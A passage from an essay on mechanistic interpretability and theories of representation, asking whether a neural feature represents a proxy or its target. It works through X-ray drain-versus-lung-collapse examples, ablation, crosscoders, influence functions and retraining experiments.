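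The drain neuron shows how this test can be inconclusive. On a scan with a drain and a healthy lung, the network gives collapse a probability of 95%, and its loss is 4.3 bits. When the engineers silence the neuron, the probability drops to 5% and the loss to 0.07 bits, so the neuron seems to have misrepresented a healthy lung as collapsed. But if the drain probe relies on this neuron, it now wrongly outputs "no drain". In that case, the intervention has corrected the information about collapse but made the information about the drain false, so it fails the control condition. Harding thinks that if two properties are correlated in the training data and researchers can't alter the information about one while preserving the information about the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent.

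### Removing a property by projection

*Iterative null-space projection* is a popular way to remove a property from a layer. Researchers train a linear probe for the property and delete the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction. They repeat both steps on what remains until no linear probe succeeds.

Harding argues that projecting out a probe's direction doesn't reliably isolate the property. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still detect the property afterward, so later layers might too. More importantly for coinciding properties, the projection can also remove information about other properties, because their probe directions may overlap with the one removed.

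A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Let D be +1 for a drain and −1 for none, and let C be the same for a collapse. Suppose one layer's activation on each scan is

D · u + C · v

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. On the 950 scans where the properties coincide, every activation is either u + v or −(u + v). A probe trained on those scans to find drains therefore learns the direction u + v. Deleting that direction leaves

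((D − C) / 2) · (u − v)

which is zero on all 950. The collapse has disappeared along with the drain, so if the network's accuracy falls, it could have been using either.

Training the probe on equal numbers of scans from all four cells solves the problem when *u* and *v* are perpendicular, but not when they overlap. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the first probe can use a direction perpendicular to *v*, and deleting that direction leaves D/2 + C along *v*. This still predicts drains better than chance, so the next round deletes *v* too. The procedure has then removed the collapse completely, even though the two properties varied independently in the probe's training data.

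Harding still thinks the method provides coarse evidence of use. For a sharper test, she suggests intervening only on inputs where the properties don't coincide, or comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. She also proposes adjusting the activations by gradient descent to change one probe's output, with a penalty for changing the others. In the layer above, that could reverse the collapse signal while keeping the drain signal. It can't work on a single on-off neuron, which has only one value to change.

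### Whether a representation has to be able to be wrong

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's information and use criteria but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants correct representation to help explain success and misrepresentation to help explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything without an account of the algorithm that uses the representation. For example, someone with an accurate map of Toronto who always lines up the compass backwards will reliably get lost. Someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well if she drives only on highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is representational even though it can't be false.

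The maps are a good objection to using improved output as the test of error. If later layers reverse a signal, or compensate for a bias in it, correcting the signal can make the output worse. Harding partly allows for this by saying that an incorrect representation typically, but not always, harms performance.

The maps don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, though. The highway map is wrong about the side streets only because it fails to meet a standard, and Harding's criterion requires no more than that. The knowledge example has a similar weakness, because the kind of internal state that counts as knowledge in one person can occur in another who is mistaken. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls the criterion redundant, but only for beliefs, which presumably can be false anyway.

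Dropping the criterion also makes it harder to deal with coinciding properties. Yetman requires that a state carry information about something, that the system be able to exploit that information, and that the state play a causal role in robust behaviour related to that thing. The drain neuron meets these conditions for drains, and also for collapsed lungs if being right 95% of the time is robust enough. Yetman allows the standard of robustness to vary with the task and environment. His conditions can therefore give the neuron both contents, but they don't settle whether it makes a mistake when a patient with a healthy lung has a drain.

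### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose the drain neuron has an activation *a* of 1 when there is a drain and 0 when there isn't, and the network's answer depends on it alone:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.89a − 2.94))

This gives 95% and 5% again. *Ablation* removes the neuron's contribution by fixing *a* at one value on every scan, usually zero or its average.

| Intervention | Answer with a drain | Answer without a drain | Average loss |
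|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| Fix *a* at its average, 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Fix *a* at zero | 5% | 5% | 2.2 bits |

Replacing the neuron's activation with its average removes the neuron's information about the scan. Setting the activation to zero does more damage because zero signals "no drain" to the later layers. Damage from either change shows that the network uses the neuron, but the extra damage from zero doesn't mean that the neuron is more important.

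*Patching* copies an activation from one real input, the donor, to another. The engineers run the network on a scan with a drain and record *a*, then run it on a scan without one and replace *a* with the recorded value. The network's answer rises from 5% to 95%. When they patch a whole layer, the choice of donor matters, because a drain-only scan and a collapse-only scan can have different effects. Patching also relies on the network having represented the donor correctly, and Harding thinks researchers shouldn't assume this when they are studying misrepresentation.

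*Steering* adds a chosen amount to a feature, often in several steps of increasing size. If the engineers raise *a* from 0 to 0.5 on a scan without a drain, the answer rises to 50%. Steering is useful for features that vary by degree because it shows how strong the feature must be before the later layers respond.

None of these results shows whether the feature represents the drain or the collapse. If the later layers use a drain as evidence of a collapse, a drain detector would raise the final answer just as much as a collapse detector.

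### What the later units infer

Yetman objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. Similarly, a signal for a collapsed lung should affect more of the network's processing than its final answer. Suppose that four-cell tests have found some later units that track the amount of air in the lung and others that track tubes. The engineers then switch on the drain neuron while the network processes a scan of a healthy patient who has no drain.

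If the volume units lower their estimate, the network has used the neuron's activity as a sign of collapse, since a collapsed lung holds less air. The same conclusion would be supported if the network searched for the edge of the lung further in from the ribs. Other changes would suggest that the network uses the activity as a sign of the drain: the tube units becoming active, a unit for previous treatment responding, or the edge-finding units beginning to ignore thin lines.

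Both kinds of effect may appear, because a network that infers a tube can go on to infer a collapse. The engineers can then switch the neuron on again while holding one group of later units at its original values:

| What the engineers hold fixed | What happens | Which content it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Tube units | The volume estimate no longer falls | *Drain*, with the lost volume inferred from the tube |
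| Volume units | The tube units no longer respond | *Collapse*, with the tube inferred from the lost volume |
| Each group in turn | The other group still responds | Neither alone, since different units use the neuron in different ways |

In the last case, on a theory in which the consumer determines content, the neuron could have one content for each group. Anyone who holds that it has only one content would need another reason for choosing which.

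The conclusions depend on whether the later units are labeled correctly. A "volume" unit trained on patients who nearly all had drains may be another tube detector, so it needs the same four-cell test as the neuron it is used to interpret.

### A maze agent that follows cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. A simple statistical model predicted where the agent would go with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

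About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at the grids, the researchers found eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

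The 11% comes from a control in which the donor mazes had different walls but the same cheese position. The smaller effect suggests that the eleven channels influenced the agent mainly through the cheese's position. A signal for the top-right corner couldn't explain the difference, because the corner is in the same place in every maze. But the effect wasn't zero, so the channels also carried something else that affected the agent's moves.

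The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. They scored each redirection by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route, so that long routes didn't score lower just because of their length. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for changing one channel and 0.695 for changing all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the agent must have had other ways of tracking it.

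This is good evidence that the agent had learned to track the cheese as well as the corner. The training data may have helped, because the cheese moved around within its block, and an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it. The patches don't show whether the channels represent *cheese*, any object that looks like it, or something closer to an instruction, such as *go here*.

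### Gender and profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender (the proxy) predicted the label as well as profession (the target) did.

The classifier used a small language model, Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each element found by their sparse autoencoders contributed to the answer. Ablating every element separately would take too long in a large model. The quickest alternative multiplies the slope of the output by the size of the change, but this can be badly wrong where the output curves. For the drain neuron, the slope at *a* = 1 is 0.28, which predicts that silencing it would lower the answer by 28 percentage points, but the real drop is 90. They mostly used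 a slower method that averages the slope at ten points between the old value and the new one, which gives about 90 for this neuron.

A person then looked at the influential elements and marked those that had nothing to do with profession, and the researchers ablated them. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The last two columns below follow from the reported accuracies by simple algebra:

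| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right on male professors and female nurses | Right on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |

When gender and profession conflicted, the original classifier followed gender about three quarters of the time. Ablation alone reversed this, so the classifier must already have learned something about profession. This fits the earlier calculation for perfect coincidence, in which training adjusts a unit for each property equally. The result also supports the labels, because the person judged the elements without biographies that separated the two properties, and the labels still predicted the effect of ablation on biographies that did.

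But the elements didn't come from the classifier's training data. Pythia-70M had learned from a large collection of general text, in which many women are professors, before anyone trained it to classify biographies, so it could have separate features for gender and profession from the start. The experiment shows that researchers can find out which existing features a classifier relies on, but not that a network trained only on coinciding properties would form separate features for them. If the hospital's network had learned only from scans where drains and collapses coincide, it might have a single feature for both, and ablating that feature would also remove the information it needs to diagnose a collapse.

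*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later repeated the test on three language models, using a faster method that needed fewer elements. It reports comparable accuracy, and the answers matched gender only about half the time.

### Harm and refusal

A similar problem arises in chatbots, which developers train to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Because the chatbot nearly always refuses when a request is harmful and rarely otherwise, a feature that is active on refused requests could represent either the harm or the refusal.

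Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of refusal to show how much each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, researchers can read refusal from that layer, but the model may not use that information. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because refusal may have other causes inside the model.

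Neither result shows whether the feature represents refusal or harm. To test this, researchers can strengthen the feature while the model reads a harmless request, then ask whether the request is harmful, a question whose correct answer isn't a refusal. If the model refuses the request but still judges it harmless, the later layers are using the feature as a signal to refuse. If the model also judges the request harmful, they are using the feature as information about the request. This is like the comparison between tube units and volume units, but it uses the model's answers instead of its internal units. Answers are weaker evidence because a model that has begun to refuse may call the request harmful only because that is consistent with refusing.

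### Activations that no input produces

Harding warns that an intervention can move activations far from their usual values and make the rest of the network behave strangely. For example, suppose a later neuron in the X-ray network responds only when the drain neuron's activation is above 1.5. No training scan raised that activation above 1, so the later neuron never activated, and gradient descent never changed its weights. If the engineers steer the drain neuron to 5, the later neuron activates, and its effect on the answer depends on its random initial weights.

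Values inside the normal range can also form abnormal combinations. When the engineers switch on the drain neuron while the network processes a scan without a tube, the other neurons still have values typical of an untreated patient. The network never received feedback on that combination during training. Patching in values from real scans keeps each value realistic but can still produce such combinations. The problem is especially hard to avoid when properties coincide in training, because any intervention that separates them creates a combination that was rare or absent there.

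In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered the language model Llama 3.1 using publicly available sparse autoencoders, and found that the results also depended heavily on the layer and strength they chose. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little. They used a strength of 2 to promote one coffee feature and 20 to suppress another. Anthropic had earlier reported a range of strengths that didn't harm a model's general abilities, but Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would pass that test.

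### When the extracted feature is a poor copy

One of the Llama features that Ronge and colleagues tested had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The model could still write about burial, but it avoided the word that begins with "coff". The label had looked right because the letters and the drink usually occur together in ordinary text. Both the input test and the intervention indicated that the feature follows the letters.

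A wrong label is easier to correct than a feature that doesn't match anything the network uses. Suppose the X-ray network represents drains along a direction *u*, and a sparse autoencoder finds a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to *u*. If the engineers delete everything along the autoencoder's direction, about 44% of the length of *u* remains, and the later layers may still detect the drain from it. If they do, a small effect would reflect the autoencoder's inaccuracy more than how the network uses the drain.

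Marks and colleagues report that their autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the network's activity. They kept this remainder as a separate item in their analysis to see how much of the network's behaviour depended on it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the test on biographies with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, which improved profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. The new elements captured some of the variation that a general autoencoder had missed.

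The size of the dictionary also affects what an ablation removes. One element in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call *feature splitting*. "Drain" might split into "drain on the left" and "drain on the right", and ablating one would leave the other working. Williams and colleagues argue that a network may have no single correct decomposition, so splitting needn't mean that researchers have failed to find the correct elements. If they are right, researchers who claim that the network uses "the drain feature" have to specify which dictionary the feature came from.

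### When a causal finding carries over to new cases

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the experiments supported. They recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they measured, which interventions they made, and which other explanations remain. For example, ablating a feature on a set of prompts measures its average effect on those prompts. That average doesn't establish what would have happened on a particular prompt if the feature had been different, or guarantee a similar effect on other kinds of prompts.

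They also explain when a method can recover separate concepts. If the mood of a text and its topic always change together in the data, the method may recover something real that is neither of them alone. As with the drain and the collapse, researchers then need examples or an intervention that separates the two. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised.

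Neel Nanda and others have argued for a more practical standard, by which a method succeeds if it does well on tasks chosen to represent the researchers' real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over to other settings only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. An ablation that removes false alarms in one hospital is useful there whatever the neuron represents, but engineers who want to use it in a second hospital need to know why it worked.

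Even the evidence that a network uses a feature can depend on which patients are tested. On the original scans, fixing the drain neuron at zero makes the answers much worse. On a ward where only 30% of patients with drains have a collapsed lung, the same intervention lowers the average loss on patients with drains from about 3 bits to 1.3. The network uses the neuron in the same way in both cases, but a test that counted only worse answers as evidence of use would detect it only on the original scans. Harding avoids this problem by testing use on inputs that the network gets right. In both cases, fixing the neuron at zero makes the answer worse for a patient who has both a drain and a collapsed lung.

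## Testing how training produced the feature

Four-cell tests and interventions can show what the drain neuron responds to and how the rest of the network uses it. On a selection-based theory, what the neuron represents also depends on its history, which its twin from the faulty disk does not share.

Engineers can study a network's history far more closely than biologists can study a frog's. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. They think the process is hard to understand because it is complex, not because researchers lack access to it. A full record takes a lot of storage, so engineers usually save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights made at intervals. They can also retrain the network from the start or train the finished network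 further.

### Following the feature through checkpoints

The engineers run the four-cell test on each saved copy of the X-ray network, using fresh scans. They then silence the neuron in each copy and measure the loss on the training scans. Suppose the copy from step 500 is the earliest in which silencing the neuron raises the loss, and in that copy the neuron is active on 70% of drain-only scans and 10% of collapse-only scans. Then the neuron was responding mostly to drains when it began to reduce the loss.

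A neuron keeps its position in the network, so the engineers can find it at every checkpoint. Elements found by sparse autoencoders are harder to follow, because a separate autoencoder trained on each checkpoint would have a different dictionary. One solution is to train a single sparse autoencoder, called a *crosscoder*, on several checkpoints together. Each of its features has one activation shared by all the checkpoints but a separate direction vector for each. If the vector for a checkpoint has almost no length, the feature is absent there.

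Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three language models with about a billion parameters each learned to match verbs with their subjects. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change a model's preference for the correct verb, and compared the effects across checkpoints:

share at one checkpoint = |effect there| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

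In the model Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", had a share of 0.02 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. Many features that mattered early responded to particular word fragments, while later ones responded to grammatical classes such as prepositions. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took roughly 12 hours on one high-end processor, so this test takes fairly little compute if the checkpoints already exist.

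The share ignores the sign of the effect, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that helped from one that did harm. A selection-based theory needs the signed effects, which Bayazit and colleagues also report.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and more complex ones tended to appear later. The features' directions after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions before it. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) had found that directions keep drifting after a feature's meaning has formed. A change of direction is therefore poor evidence that a feature's content has changed.

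A crosscoder feature has a single activation for all checkpoints, so it can't gradually change what it responds to. This weakness matters more for a proxy and its target. If a neuron responded to collapses at first and to drains later, a crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another appearing.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints and matched features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. This rule has the opposite weakness, because it could treat a switch from a drain detector to a collapse detector as a single stable feature. The two detectors have a correlation of 0.9 on the thousand X-rays. The engineers can avoid this problem by matching features on equal numbers of scans from the four cells, where the correlation is zero.

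In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found 51 features that persisted through most of training. Of these, 37 had appeared by step 1,000, and about 35% were weakly active before training started. On a selection-based theory, this initial chance activity is like a mutation, since it acquires a function only if training keeps it because of what it does.

Removing all 51 features together raised the loss by 0.90 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Removing 49 similar but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 nats, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gap was clearer in a model with 410 million parameters, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. But in the first, smaller model, nearly all of the effect came from 19 features with doubtful labels, many of which responded to stray characters. Removing the 32 features with clearer labels changed the loss by only 0.001 nats. A feature can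 therefore have a clear label and persist through much of training even though the finished model barely depends on it. To find out whether the feature helped earlier, researchers would have to remove it at earlier checkpoints.

### Estimating which scans strengthened it

The second test, *data attribution*, looks for the training examples that made a feature what it is. The direct method is to retrain the network once without each example and compare the results. For the hospital, that means a thousand extra training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible and describes the usual substitute, an *influence function*, which estimates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight:

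influence of example z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here f is the quantity the engineers want to explain, such as the strength of a feature, and ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of the loss on example z. H is the curvature of the average loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

We can work this out for a network that relies on one drain unit, with a value of +1 for a drain and −1 for no drain. Its outgoing weight settles at 2.94, which gives answers of 95% and 5%. With the loss in natural logarithms, H is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The estimated effect of removing one scan on that weight is:

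| Scan removed | Number of such scans | Change in the drain unit's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both properties, or neither | 950 | −0.001 |
| Only one property | 50 | +0.020 |

Each of the 950 scans slightly strengthened the network's reliance on the drain, and each of the fifty weakened it 19 times as much. The estimate is accurate for a single scan, since retraining without one of the fifty raises the weight by 0.0202. It fails for all fifty together, because adding up the individual changes predicts a weight of 3.94, but without those scans nothing stops the weight from growing indefinitely.

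*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that H generally has no inverse in a neural network, and that even approximating the inverse takes a lot of computation for large models.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the method to single parts of a language model. They used f to measure how well one part does its job, and included only that part's weights in the calculation. Their main example was the *induction head*, a component that raises the probability of "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text.

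The texts that most influenced these heads were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of repeated letters. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence. Chen and colleagues also traced influential texts in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain models of that size. They describe their experiments on sparse autoencoder features as preliminary.

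Attribution identifies influential examples, but not which of their properties matter. An XML file, for instance, contains repetition, tags and brackets. To narrow this down, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the influential texts and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16% in four small models. This supports the structural explanation, though the generated text could share more than repetition with the originals.

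The method also measures only an example's direct influence on the chosen part of the network. In the X-ray network, a scan could strengthen the drain neuron indirectly by training an earlier layer to detect edges, and the calculation would miss that effect.

### When every training scan has both properties or neither

Both tests depend on the fifty scans that show a drain or a collapse but not both. On the training scans, the neuron's activity and the rise in loss when the engineers silence it fit the drain and the collapse equally well at every checkpoint.

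The engineers could still run new scans that separate drains from collapses through the old checkpoints. They might find that the neuron was sensitive to drains at step 500, which would matter on Neander's theory. But training never used those scans, so the neuron's response to them had no effect on its weights. The result wouldn't show whether the neuron lowered the loss by tracking drains or by tracking collapses.

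Attribution fails for a similar reason. Every scan that strengthened the neuron by activating it shows both a drain and a collapse, so the list of influential scans supports either as what the neuron represents. As before, replacing the labels with records of drain insertions changes no gradient, so it doesn't change any scan's influence. The formula doesn't apply to the simple network, because the weight never settles at a value where the engineers could measure H.

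### Retraining on different scans

In the third test, the engineers remove the fifty dissociating scans from the training data, or add more of them, and retrain the network. They keep the same starting weights and, as far as possible, the same order of scans. They then look for a feature in the retrained network that matches the drain neuron.

At the start of the original training, the average pull on a ready-made drain unit is 0.45. Removing the fifty scans raises it to 0.5, so a drain detector should form at least as easily, whatever the original neuron represented. Adding 900 scans, half showing only a drain and half only a collapse, is more informative because a drain then no longer predicts a collapse, and the pull falls to zero. If no drain detector forms in that run, the original neuron probably formed because drains predicted collapses. If one still forms, it may serve another purpose,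 such as helping the network ignore tubes when locating the edge of the lung.

A neuron's position is a poor guide to its counterpart in another run, especially if the starting weights differ. The engineers therefore match neurons by what they respond to:

1. Run both networks on the same fresh scans, with equal numbers from the four cells.
2. Calculate the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other.
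3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and discard pairs below a threshold.

Stecher and colleagues used this kind of pairing between checkpoints. Researchers can also match features by comparing their directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches features between crosscoders trained from three random starts if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7. This method suits crosscoders trained on the same network's activity, but it can fail for separately trained networks, which can represent the same property along unrelated directions.

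A network's random starting weights alone can change what it learns, as they did for the agents that chose between colours and shapes. The engineers therefore need to train several networks on the original scans and several on the altered ones. They should also check the networks before training, because an untrained network can show a matching response by chance. All this is practical for a network trained on a thousand X-rays but not for a large language model.

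Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and changed the data only around the period when induction heads appear. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating randomly chosen texts had little effect. But the models eventually reached similar scores in every case. In another run, Chen and colleagues left out 95% of the texts during part of this period, and the heads still continued to develop.

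These results show why it is hard to interpret a feature that returns when a model is retrained without some of the data. A text can help form a head in one run even if other texts would have formed it anyway. Similarly, if a drain detector forms in a run that leaves out a group of scans, those scans may still have strengthened the original neuron.

Retraining produces a different network. The engineers can accept Artiga's objection to basing content on a history that never happened and still use the new run as evidence about what caused the original result. But this evidence is indirect, because changing the scans can also change which other features form and how they compete with the neuron.

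### Training the finished network further

For the fourth test, the engineers continue training the finished network on equal numbers of scans from the four cells. At each checkpoint, they measure what the neuron responds to and how much the network's answer depends on the neuron. The neuron might respond more to collapses, or it might keep responding to drains while the network comes to rely on another feature. This takes much less computing than retraining from the start, but the engineers have to find and label enough scans that show a drain or a collapse but not both.

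Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed what happens to a feature when a network learns a second task. In the simplest version of their model, one later unit reads one feature, and each training step changes the feature's direction φ by

change in φ = −η (γs − β) w

where w is the direction that the later unit reads, γ is how strongly it relies on the feature, and s is the feature's average squared activation. β measures how well the feature predicts the new label, as the average of the label times the activation. If we code the labels as +1 and −1, β for the drain neuron is 0.45 on the original scans and zero on the balanced ones. With β at zero, each step reduces γ until the later unit no longer relies on the feature.

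This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the drain unit's outgoing weight fell to zero. Neither calculation rules out a shift towards collapses in a real network, because both assume that the feature keeps responding to the same property. Masip and colleagues take the features' identities as given and study how the network stores and reads them.

Their analysis also reveals a possible false positive. A feature that is inactive throughout the new task gets no gradient, but it can still fade because of *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The engineers can repeat the test without weight decay to check whether the drain neuron lost influence because it no longer helped.

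Masip and colleagues also used crosscoders to trace features in a Vision Transformer, an image network, as it learned parts of the CIFAR-10 image collection one after another. Crosscoders can also compare larger models before and after further training. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained one on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its base model to look for features that affect the use of the word "wait".

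*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which studies narrow fine-tuning, describes a common measure for such comparisons. The measure is the length of a feature's direction in the base model divided by the sum of its lengths in the two models. A value near 1 means only the base model has the feature, and a value near 0.5 means both have it. For the drain neuron, a value near 0.5 would suggest that the feature survived, but not that later layers still use it.

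Further training adds to the neuron's training history. If the neuron becomes a collapse detector, it may have acquired the function of detecting collapses only during that further training. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will change features' directions but preserve what they respond to, a prediction they leave for future work. Even if they are right, a preserved response wouldn't show why the original training favoured it.

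### What the results would mean on each theory

None of these studies tested whether a feature has the content that a selection-based theory assigns to it. Stecher and colleagues describe training as "selecting" features, but they call their evidence correlational and didn't compare a proxy with a target. Chen and colleagues changed the training data, but they measured how well heads performed a known job.

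In every row of the table except the second, the feature is a drain detector at the end of the original training on the thousand scans. The table covers only *drain* and *collapse* as possible contents, and only the feature as it is before any further training. Its entries depend on three assumptions: Neander's theory excludes causes that act through a doctor's decision; for Millikan and Shea, the feature alone determines the answer unless a result points to another use for drains; and for Buckner, the training program is part of the system.

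| Test | Result | Neander | Millikan | Shea | Buckner | Left tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | It followed drains when it first lowered the loss | Drain | Collapse | Collapse | No answer | Millikan, Shea |
| Checkpoints | It followed collapses from then on | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | No answer | Neander, Millikan, Shea |
| Attribution | Drain-only scans weakened it | Drain | Collapse | Collapse | No answer | Millikan, Shea |
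| Attribution | Drain-only scans strengthened it | Drain | Drain | Drain | No answer | Neander, Millikan, Shea |
| Retraining | No match forms once drains stop predicting collapses | Drain | Collapse | Collapse | No answer | Millikan, Shea |
| Retraining | A match still forms because the network has another use for drains | Drain | Drain | Drain | No answer | Neander, Millikan, Shea |
| Further training | It shifts to collapses | Drain | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Millikan, Shea, Buckner |
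| Further training | It falls out of use and another feature takes over | Drain | Collapse | Collapse | None for this feature | Millikan, Shea |
| Further training | It still follows drains and the network uses it as before, for another purpose | Drain | Drain | Drain | Drain | All four |

If every training scan has both properties or neither, the first two tests can't support the entries for Millikan and Shea. They can then hold that the feature represents *collapse* only if the way the radiologists produced the labels counts as part of the history.

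Millikan's and Shea's theories give the same answer in every row, so these results can't favor one over the other. The theories could give different answers if later units combined the drain with other signs of a collapse, and the engineers would have to intervene on those units to establish whether they do.

Buckner's theory gives an answer only for further training, because it depends on where learning would lead. His column can differ from the others without contradicting them, because he is open to there being several tiers of content, with natural selection and simple reinforcement producing more basic kinds than learning from prediction errors does. He also assigns his kind of content to whole agents, not their parts, so any entry for a single neuron is doubtful.
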